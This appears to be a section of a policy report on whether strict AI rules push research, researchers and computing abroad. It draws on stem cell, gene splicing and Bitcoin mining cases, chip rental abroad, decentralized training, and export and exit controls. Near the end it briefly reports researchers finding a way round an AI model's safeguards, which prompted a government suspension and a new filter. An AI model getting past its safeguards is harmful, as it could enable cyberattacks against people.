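In *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), Levine also reported that stem cell laboratory heads were 5.3 times as likely as others to have received a job offer from abroad in the past year. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the figure along with his estimate that 12 per cent of them had both a foreign and a domestic offer. A job offer doesn't always lead to a move, and universities everywhere were competing for people in a fashionable new field. Over a third of all offers to stem cell scientists came from California, where voters had approved $3 billion for the research in 2004.

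The addresses on scientists' papers are better evidence of who left. They show that moves abroad by human embryonic stem cell researchers rose briefly in 2003 and soon fell back, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Among researchers who changed city, the share going to California rose from about 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006. California's permissive rules seem to have attracted some people who might otherwise have left the country.

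The rules were only one influence on where stem cell scientists wanted to go. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that permissive policies predicted which countries scientists preferred, but that China appealed mostly to those of Chinese origin. The 2019 survey of AI researchers found much the same.

Other governments saw an opportunity, as Belrose expects they would after an AI pause. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people said the field was a strategic one to enter because the United States and others were reluctant. American scientists kept their place partly because, as Furman and colleagues note, even countries with supportive policies offered far less funding than was available in the United States.

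### Gene splicing in Cambridge and at Porton Down

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss its dangers, and the US government then adopted safety rules for the research it funded. The rules required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, with P-4 as the highest level.

Walter Gilbert, a biologist at Harvard, was trying to make bacteria produce insulin. For a year his team used a P-3 laboratory at the nearby Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) while Harvard finished building its own (The Harvard Crimson, 1978). By July 1978 the team had a strain of bacteria that made a form of rat insulin. Work on human insulin required stricter conditions, so Gilbert took his students and postdoctoral researchers to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment.

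In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert describes flying abroad with "a laboratory in a kit", renting a car and working there for a month. The attempt failed because stray rat DNA had contaminated the human material, and the team ended up with the genetic code for rat insulin again.

It isn't clear that Gilbert made this trip to escape strict rules, though people sometimes cite it as proof that such rules drive science abroad. A second report in The Harvard Crimson (1978) said that the experiment was possible only in Britain because the rules there were less strict. Gilbert, however, stresses that Porton Down gave him access to P-4 laboratories, where he had to change all his clothes, shower on the way in and out, and keep a gas mask at hand. He seems to have travelled as much to find a secure enough laboratory as to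 avoid the rules, and he went home afterwards.

The rival team that won the race changed its method because of the restriction, but stayed in California. In August 1978 scientists at Genentech, a new company near San Francisco, got bacteria to make human insulin from synthesised genes, as Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* recounts. The American rules restricted genes that chemists had built from scratch less than genes copied from human tissue.

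Cambridge, Massachusetts, Gilbert's home city, became a centre of the industry despite regulating early. In early 1977, after months of public hearings, it adopted safety rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call them the most restrictive in the country. The city council later voted eight to one to extend the rules to private firms, and it made the firms share the cost of enforcement. The firms affected included Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found and which was planning a laboratory in the city. According to The Harvard Crimson, Biogen's officials said they would be happy to follow the federal guidelines.

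Biogen opened the laboratory in 1982. *From Controversy to Cure* reports that Alfred Vellucci, who had cast the lone vote against allowing such work, said at the opening that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes".

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that the local rules helped the industry grow. The federal rules covered funded research but not commercial products, so a company that wanted to build a factory could not be sure what the city would allow ten years later, and banks were reluctant to lend. Clear local rules made the loans safer, and neighbouring towns copied the rules. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler adds that Biogen once reminded Cambridge to restore the rules after the city accidentally left them out of its published bylaws.

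The explanation is plausible, but Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, and we can't know how it would have developed without the rules. Scheffler acknowledges that some firms at first looked for places with weaker regulation, mostly in California. The safest conclusion is that moderate rules did not stop a cluster from forming where the scientists already were, though a total ban might have.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

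Of the three cases, bitcoin mining is the most like AI in its need for specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Miners use machines to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the winners earn new bitcoins. In May 2021 China's government announced a crackdown, and over the following weeks several provinces ordered mines to close.

The best figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where mining takes place from the internet addresses of machines in cooperating mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings. By its count, China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44 per cent in May 2021 to zero in July. Total mining power fell 38 per cent in June alone, which suggests that most Chinese miners did switch off their machines.

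Much of the equipment then reappeared abroad, and no other case here shows an activity leaving a country so quickly. The American share of mining rose from 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August, when Kazakhstan had 18 per cent and Russia 11. By the end of the year, total mining power had returned to its level before the ban. The percentages exaggerate the inflow somewhat, since every other country's share would have risen when China's machines shut down, even if none had moved abroad. The recovery in total mining power is stronger evidence of a move, though some of it came from newly made machines.

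China's recorded share then jumped from zero to 22 per cent in September. Nobody can rebuild that much capacity in a month, so the Cambridge researchers concluded that many miners had kept mining in secret or quietly resumed, hiding their location behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safer. The zero recorded for July and August was therefore probably wrong. In January 2022 China still had 21 per cent, the second-largest share in the world, and Reuters reported in late 2025 that it had about 14 per cent.

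China's share in September was about 30 million trillion guesses a second. The best machines then on sale used roughly 30 joules per trillion guesses, so the hidden miners would have needed at least 900 megawatts, as much as five to seven of the 100,000-chip AI clusters described earlier. They could hide this much because mining machines don't need to be in one place. A miner can run a few hundred in a warehouse or beside a small hydroelectric dam, with an ordinary internet connection.

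Kazakhstan's experience also shows that a country may not keep the miners who move there. The influx of machines strained its electricity grid, the authorities cut power to miners that winter, and the country's share fell to 13 per cent by January.

### Which cases resemble AI

| Case | Type of rule | What moved | How much and how fast | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure | No known developer or team | None in 11 months | Nothing to return |
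| EU AI Act | Disclosure, safety duties and some banned uses | No known frontier developer | No reliable count | Nothing known to return |
| Stem cells, United States | Limit on federal money | Projects, towards private money, supportive states and foreign partners; few people | Output 35 to 40% below expectations, lowest in 2003 | Yes, by 2007 |
| Gene splicing, United States | Safety and laboratory rules | One experiment, with its team | A month in 1978 | Yes, at once |
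| Bitcoin mining, China | Ban | Machines | Recorded share from 44% to zero in two months | Partly and covertly, to 22% by September 2021 |

Disclosure rules and bans produced such different results that neither is a good guide to the other. Nobody is known to have left California over SB 53, but that does not show that nobody would leave over a halt to training. Nor does Bitcoin mining show how companies would respond to a law that only requires them to publish a safety plan, because mining companies could not stay open legally in China, whereas a developer can comply with SB 53 and carry on. The constrained countries in the stem cell study may be the best guide to rules of intermediate strictness, such as a licence for the largest training runs. Those countries lost more than half of their expected share of the field over a decade, even though they kept most of their scientists.

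How easily the work can move also matters. Gilbert's team could carry what it needed on an aeroplane, which no frontier laboratory can do with a cluster. A mining machine earns money on its own as soon as it is plugged in. AI chips are as easy to ship as mining machines, but for frontier training they have to work together at a single site. xAI's speed in Memphis suggests that a company with a suitable building and electricity abroad could restart within months, while one that had to build the site first would need years. The chips might also need an export licence, which Chinese miners did not need to send their machines to Texas.

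The cases also differ in how much the strict jurisdiction offered that its rivals lacked. China held almost half of all mining, but other countries had spare electricity and were willing to sell it, so the miners lost little by leaving. American stem cell scientists would have found looser rules in Singapore or Israel but much less money. California's position resembles China's, because Texas or Tennessee can offer a developer the same national market and plenty of electricity. The United States as a whole resembles the stem cell case, because anyone who left would find far less compute elsewhere. A middle power that acted alone would have much less to offer researchers to stay, but it would also have no frontier programme to lose.

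Speed matters more in AI than it did in these other fields. American stem cell research took about six years to recover, and the United States kept its lead because its competitors were small. In AI, the best Chinese models are only months behind, so a three-year slump like the one after 2001 would be long enough for China to overtake. Supporters of a pause would consider such a slump a success if work elsewhere did not speed up to compensate. In stem cell research, some work elsewhere did speed up, although the United States had restricted only funding.

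An American ban on frontier training would be a complete prohibition like China's, in a country that holds most of the key inputs, on work that needs large fixed sites. Those three features have never occurred together. The stem cell record suggests that most scientists would stay and look for permitted work or foreign partners. The mining record suggests that owners of idle chips would try to sell or ship them within weeks, and that some would keep running them in secret. On this evidence, a government that imposed a ban would need to monitor the hardware first.

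## Working and computing across borders without moving

Many of China's Bitcoin miners responded to the ban by staying put and hiding. Belrose thought that researchers under an AI pause would not have to leave home either, because they could work remotely. A researcher could take a remote job with a foreign laboratory, a company could rent computers abroad without moving its staff, or a group could split the training of one model among computers in several countries. So far, only renting computers abroad has given developers a serious way round a national rule.

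### Working for a foreign laboratory

Researchers who collaborate over long distances produce slightly fewer original ideas. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020 in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, which *Nature* published in 2023. They called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the papers it had built on, a sign that it had replaced them. On their scale from -1 to 1, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while a 2001 paper on the human genome scores just below zero.

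When a paper's authors all worked in the same city, 28 per cent of papers scored above zero, compared with 22 per cent when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the share fell from 67 to 55 per cent. Most of this gap reflects other differences between the teams. After the researchers controlled for field, period, team size and the individual authors, the figures for papers were 20.4 and 19.5 per cent, a relative fall of about 4 per cent. The fall for patents was about 3 per cent. Long-distance papers received more citations, the usual measure of influence.

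Distance had a larger effect on how teams divided the work. Lin and colleagues analysed authors' own statements about their contributions to some 90,000 papers. They found that the same scientist helped to conceive the research 63 per cent of the time in an on-site team and 51 per cent in a remote one, while the share who performed experiments hardly changed. Junior scientists lost most, because famous and little-known authors rarely developed ideas together at a distance. Lingfei Wu, a co-author, told Wright of *Physics Magazine* that young researchers therefore need to be able to move freely between countries.

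Newer studies of companies suggest that experienced staff cope well with distance. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, found that software engineers who worked in the same building as their whole team received 22 per cent more comments on their code. But sitting together also meant that engineers wrote less code, especially senior engineers, who presumably spent the time helping others. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, studied 1,612 employees of a Chinese travel company in an experiment. Those who worked from home two days a week were a third less likely to quit, and their performance reviews were no worse over the next two years. They still saw their colleagues on the other three days, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who are never in the office.

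None of these studies covers a frontier laboratory. Much of such a laboratory's work is engineering and experiments, which remote teams do fairly well, so an experienced researcher could probably help a foreign programme a good deal from home. The programme would gain most if it already had a strong team on site. A country without one would need the researcher to provide direction and train beginners, which are both harder to do remotely.

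Frontier companies mostly want their staff in an office. In its 2025 job advertisements, Anthropic asked staff to spend at least a quarter of their working time there, while OpenAI asked for three days a week and offered help with relocation. Companies often prefer to open an office near the people they want rather than hire them remotely. OpenAI opened one in Zurich around three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind's office in the same city, though all three left for Meta about six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic also have researchers in London. Opening offices near researchers resembles how companies in Glennon's study responded to visa limits. A foreign laboratory could open an office in a country that had restricted its own developers, but the office would be subject to that country's rules.

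Some employers have relied on remote staff abroad even for sensitive work. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that Microsoft used engineers in China, among other places, to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. People handling sensitive data had to be American citizens or permanent residents, and Microsoft met this requirement by having "digital escorts" supervise the foreign engineers. Senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about the arrangement until journalists exposed it. A law signed in December 2025 now bars engineers in China and other adversarial countries from this work.

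### North Korea's remote workers

Employers can also be wrong about who their remote staff are. North Korea has programmers work remotely under false identities, from abroad or from inside the country, to earn foreign currency. In March 2024 a United Nations panel of experts reported estimates of about 3,000 such workers abroad and 1,000 inside the country, who together earned $250 million to $600 million a year. That is $62,500 to $150,000 each, roughly what ordinary programmers earn in rich countries.

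In June 2025 the US Justice Department said North Korean workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies in the schemes it was then prosecuting. One was a Californian defence contractor that develops equipment using AI, where the intruders had accessed data that American law forbids it to export. The next month a court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans work for 309 American businesses, which had paid more than $17 million.

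These cases show that payroll and identity checks can fail at hundreds of companies at once for years, but the comparison with AI researchers is inexact. North Korea's programmers deceive their employers, whereas a researcher evading a ban at home would probably have the foreign laboratory's help in deceiving the government, which should make the job easier to hide. On the other hand, most North Korean workers do routine programming that thousands of people could do, and nobody notices who is doing it. Few people can lead frontier research, and their colleagues and competitors tend to know where they work.

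### Renting computers in another country

Chinese developers have shown that a company can keep its researchers at home and do its computing abroad. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced chips to China, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy those chips and rent them out to a company in Hangzhou. There is no reliable public total for computing done this way, but the press has reported several cases. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, served Chinese customers from several data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips into China, which would be illegal. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that another company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for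 Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described a similar arrangement in Indonesia, where a Shanghai company had secured access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Renting was generally legal because of how American export law defines an export. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that a 2018 law lets the president control the export, re-export and transfer of physical goods, software and technology. If a chip stays in Johor while someone in China sends it work, no controlled item has crossed the border. However, giving a customer remote access to controlled technology, such as restricted technical data, could count as an export, and Americans who supported certain activities might need a licence. Chinese companies also could not avoid the controls by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement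 of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirms that such sales have needed a licence since 2023, wherever the subsidiary is. The obvious alternative was to rent from a company that was not Chinese.

Congress has been slow to close this gap. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let BIS directly regulate remote access to a controlled item, as well as its export. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025 (Senator McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November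 2026. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A separate bill from June would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes this reporting as voluntary.

The Trump administration then acted without Congress. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, a practice to which Kimi K3 had drawn wider attention. A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November and, according to BIS (2026), should stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

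The rule applies to the chips rather than to the rental service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were serving them before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals contestable, so the courts may have to decide how far BIS can go under existing law.

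"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a cluster of that size would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, but it could repeat Motif 3's training run, at about 10^24 operations, in less than six weeks. The rule therefore permits small Chinese projects and serving customers, but training a frontier model would require far more chips than the threshold allows.

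Governments that host the data centres have so far complied with the rule. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and some of those projects depend on Chinese demand. Even so, the Malaysian government told its data centres to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The data centres need American chips, so the government had little choice.

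The rule does not stop American companies from training abroad. It was written to keep Chinese companies out. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters. If the United States banned large training runs only within its borders, an American developer could still rent a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and direct the work from San Francisco.

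The four-year delay between the first American chip controls, in October 2022, and the rule on renting shows the risk of leaving a gap in such a ban. During that time Chinese companies built their businesses around rented chips, other companies built data centres to serve them, and both gained an interest in keeping rentals outside the controls.

### Training one model in several countries

Developers normally train a model in one data centre because the chips have to communicate constantly. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips process a batch of data, adjust the model's weights slightly and share the update, often several times a second. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending a full copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection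 would take about 19 minutes.

Researchers have reduced the problem by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps hundreds, before the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes and combine them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. A large company can spread a run over several of its own data centres, or volunteers and small companies can pool their chips over the internet with nobody in overall control.

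Volunteers have trained only models that are small by frontier standards. In late 2024, the American company Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Covenant-72B, which a network of contributors finished in early 2026, is among the largest since then. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is half as many as Motif 3 took and about a two-hundredth of 10^26. Its developers compared it with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

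Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that the compute behind such projects has been growing about 20-fold a year. If that continued from Covenant-72B, a project would reach 10^26 operations around the end of 2027. But Epoch AI thinks these developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, even though training at that scale over the internet is technically feasible. The two models above support its caution. Training compute grew eightfold between them in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year. That is close to the growth Epoch AI projects for the largest conventional runs, so the volunteers would stay about as far behind as they are now. The 20-fold figure is probably so high largely because the early projects were very small.

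Reinforcement learning may be easier to distribute than the pretraining these figures describe, because the model's attempts at its tasks are separate and the computers running them don't need to communicate much. In 2025, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning on chips from many contributors to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. A group that started from a strong open-weight model could therefore skip pretraining, the hardest part to distribute. It would still need a lot of chips, and its result would depend on someone else having published a good model.

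Large companies have more use for dispersed training. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could run a ten-gigawatt training project across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. That is more than sixty times the power a 100,000-chip cluster uses. Developers would spread the project out because no single place may be able to supply that much electricity, though Epoch AI expects them to build individual sites of several gigawatts first. Each site would still draw about 800 megawatts, so dispersal would do little to hide them, and one company would control them all.

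Dispersed training is a problem mainly for rules that limit the size of a single site. Ten data centres in ten countries, each with a tenth of the chips, could all be under a limit that the whole project exceeds. The American remote-access rule addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, including sites linked only digitally. It isn't clear whether that would cover sites with different owners that exchange an update every few hours. A rule that counts all the operations used to train a model, wherever they were performed, would avoid this problem, but a regulator would have to rely on the developer to report the total honestly.

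### When AI models do the research

All of this assumes that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude's judgement about research has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude tried to choose a better next step than a human researcher had chosen at difficult points in real projects. It matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

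The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises a scenario from Anthropic in which humans keep control over the direction of research and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic sees itself on this path, but says that human review of code has become the new bottleneck.

This gives a government more reason to worry about whole companies leaving, but less reason to worry about individual researchers. A company that needs 100 people can move abroad more easily than one that needs 10,000, and those 100 could direct the AI systems doing the research from anywhere with an internet connection. But the company would also lose less when someone left, especially if a model could do that person's work. A foreign laboratory that hired that person would gain little if it had a similar model.

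Automated AI research would happen wherever the chips are, because model weights are much easier to move than the hardware that runs them. Even the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 would cross a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under twenty minutes, while a large supply of chips and electricity takes months or years to set up somewhere new. As automation spreads, a country that hosts much of the world's AI compute would therefore gain control over research, and a country that mainly supplies talented graduates would lose some. Keeping strong weights from being stolen or published would also matter more, because anyone with the weights and enough chips could run their own AI researchers.

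This change is incomplete. Anthropic estimates that people still led about three-quarters of its research and development in August, and other companies may be further behind. It would be too soon for a government to write rules that assume researchers no longer matter, but a rule meant to last ten years should not depend on where researchers live.

### What remote work lets people escape

Some national rules are easy to get round without emigrating, and others are not.

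| Rule | How someone could get round it from home | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on large training runs within the country | Rent computers abroad | Cover residents' and companies' training anywhere |
| A limit on the size of a single data centre | Spread the run over several sites | Count linked sites together, or count operations per model |
| A limit on visas for foreign researchers | The company employs them abroad | Limit what the company may do abroad |
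| A limit on who may buy chips | Rent chips that someone else bought | License sellers according to who will use the chips |
| A ban on residents doing certain work for anyone | Hide the work | Better detection |

The last row matters most for Belrose's prediction. A researcher who works from California for a foreign laboratory is still subject to American law. If that law made it an offence to help train a model above some limit, it would apply to the researcher even if the employer and the chips were abroad. The authorities could question the researcher, search the house, freeze a bank account and bring charges, as they did with the Arizona woman who helped North Korea's programmers, but they would have much less power over the foreign laboratory.

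Violations would be hard to detect, as they were with the programmers. A government could look for foreign salaries and unusual network traffic, but a careful researcher might go unnoticed for years. Still, few people would risk being caught for a job they could do legally after moving. A rule on what residents may do would therefore discourage remote work more than emigration, and would give those determined to continue a reason to leave. A rule that only restricted training within the country would not give them that reason, because they could keep working from home using rented chips abroad.

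## Rules that reach people, products and chips abroad

Governments make some rules extraterritorial, which means they bind people, firms or products outside the country. In AI, governments have attached such rules to products, chips, people and access to finished models. The displacement claim assumes that AI rules will cover only residents or domestic data centres, so that a researcher can escape them by emigrating and a company by training abroad.

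### Products sold in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. If Mistral moved its researchers from Paris to San Francisco and kept selling to French customers, its duties under the Act would stay the same.

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must assess risks, test the models against attack and report serious incidents. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says the EU has had the power to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, and puts the Act's highest fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. That fine is for banned uses of AI. The maximum for general-purpose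 models is €15 million or 3 per cent. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

American companies that do most of their research in the United States signed the EU's code of practice, which suggests they take the rules seriously. It is too early to say how they would respond to a fine.

A developer can avoid the Act by giving up its European customers. The Act also exempts most research and testing before release, so a company that trained a dangerous model abroad and used it only internally would largely fall outside it. A product rule can therefore impose safety tests on companies that have moved away, but it can't stop them from training models. It is also weak against a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no European offices or revenue to lose.

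China has a stricter product rule. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every AI service offered to the public there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. They conclude that an industry can still move fast under such reviews. China's record supports this conclusion, though China also makes it hard for its leading developers to leave.

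### Chips

American export controls cover many chips made abroad. If a factory in Taiwan makes an advanced processor using American technology or software, the US government can require a licence before anyone ships it to China. The controls began in October 2022, and the government later extended them to other countries from which chips might be diverted.

The most ambitious of these rules was the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its three tiers: eighteen close allies had preferential access, most other countries had a cap on the computing power they could import, and countries under an American arms embargo faced near-total restriction. The middle tier included Switzerland, Poland and Israel, and some of the allies in it objected strongly. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 and did not replace it with another general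 framework.

The rule might not have kept newcomers from training large models. Its basic cap allowed a middle-tier country the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. At the efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. The cap would have limited the experiments needed to prepare for such a run much more than the run itself.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls on China have failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the restrictions grew. They add that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, and that in 2026 they accounted for about 61 per cent of usage among its top models. These figures measure popularity among price-conscious developers, not capability. The narrowing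 gap is better evidence, but nobody knows how small the gap would be if China had been free to buy whatever it wanted. China still has far less AI compute than the United States, so the controls seem to have restricted its hardware much more than the quality of its best models.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market weaken the controls, and concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Renting chips in third countries was one such gap for four years. Even imperfect controls, though, may be enough to deter large laboratories from moving abroad to escape national rules. Smugglers can supply a small project, but a laboratory leaving California would need tens of thousands of chips working together at one site and would have trouble hiding where they came from.

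### Americans at Chinese chip factories

In October 2022 the United States also barred "US persons" from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence, even if no American product was involved. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and anyone else while they are in the United States. An American engineer helping to make advanced chips in Shanghai therefore needed a licence to continue.

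Within days of the rule, American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of Chinese factories, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Some Americans at Chinese chip companies left their jobs. There is no reliable count of how many did, but a widely shared claim that every American in the industry had resigned overnight was exaggerated.

This is the closest existing model for a safety rule that follows researchers abroad. It shows that a government can still constrain citizens who emigrate, since Americans abroad usually want to keep their passports, visit their families and avoid prosecution. But a determined person can escape it by giving up citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC and was an American citizen for years, has since done so.

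The larger weakness for AI is that many researchers in the United States aren't American. Most of the top ones took their first degree elsewhere, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. Many are now citizens or permanent residents, so a rule copied from 2022 would still cover them if they moved abroad. An Indian engineer on a work visa, however, would stop being a US person on leaving the country. The rule would therefore least restrict foreigners on temporary visas, who probably find it easiest to move.

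### China's exit controls and the Manus case

China tries to stop people from leaving. *China's government restricts foreign travel for AI specialists and their families* (InternetUA, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Beijing has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, since early 2026. By September the spouses and children of certain executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Bloomberg's anonymous sources expected the list to grow.

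These people need prior approval but don't face a complete ban, according to *Ever Wider Controls on China's AI and Semiconductor Talent* (Wu, 2026). China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists, important university researchers and managers of state companies. New national rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people thought to endanger the country's industrial or technological security, as *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) also reports.

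The start-up Manus shows how far China will go to pursue a company that has already left. Its Chinese founders built an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. In the summer of 2025 they moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed the Chinese operations. Meta agreed to buy the company that December for about $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened a review in January 2026, and in March they called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026).

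On 27 April China's planning agency issued a one-line statement that prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw, without giving reasons (OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)). The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity. That wording let China focus on technology and founders that had come from China rather than on the Singaporean company.

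Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion for a buyback, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). A week later, Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* relayed a report that early backers, including Tencent, planned to pay the full $2 billion. Manus announced in August that it would become independent again and delete some user data (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)). By early September the original founders were running it, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It isn't clear whether the founders can travel freely again.

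China won this case because the founders went back when it called them and because Meta had reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing. A founder who stayed abroad, with no close family or investors in China, would have been harder to reach. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders who had hoped to move abroad. But Fortune (2026) suggests that founders may now set up overseas from the start, and Bloomberg's report similarly suggests that ambitious researchers may leave early in their careers.

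If so, China's controls will cause it to keep its current experts but lose some future ones. The controls could also discourage Chinese researchers in California from going home, because those who return may need permission to leave again. Neither effect would show up for several years.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

In June, the United States used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and had released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to restrict access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own employees. Anthropic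 had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the likely legal mechanism. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department has used such letters before to stop chip sales to China.

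The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the flaw could make the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order blocked foreigners' access to Fable but not to the ability that worried the government.

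On 26 June the government let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the order. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for tests. The order therefore changed Anthropic's behaviour more than it kept the technology inside the United States.

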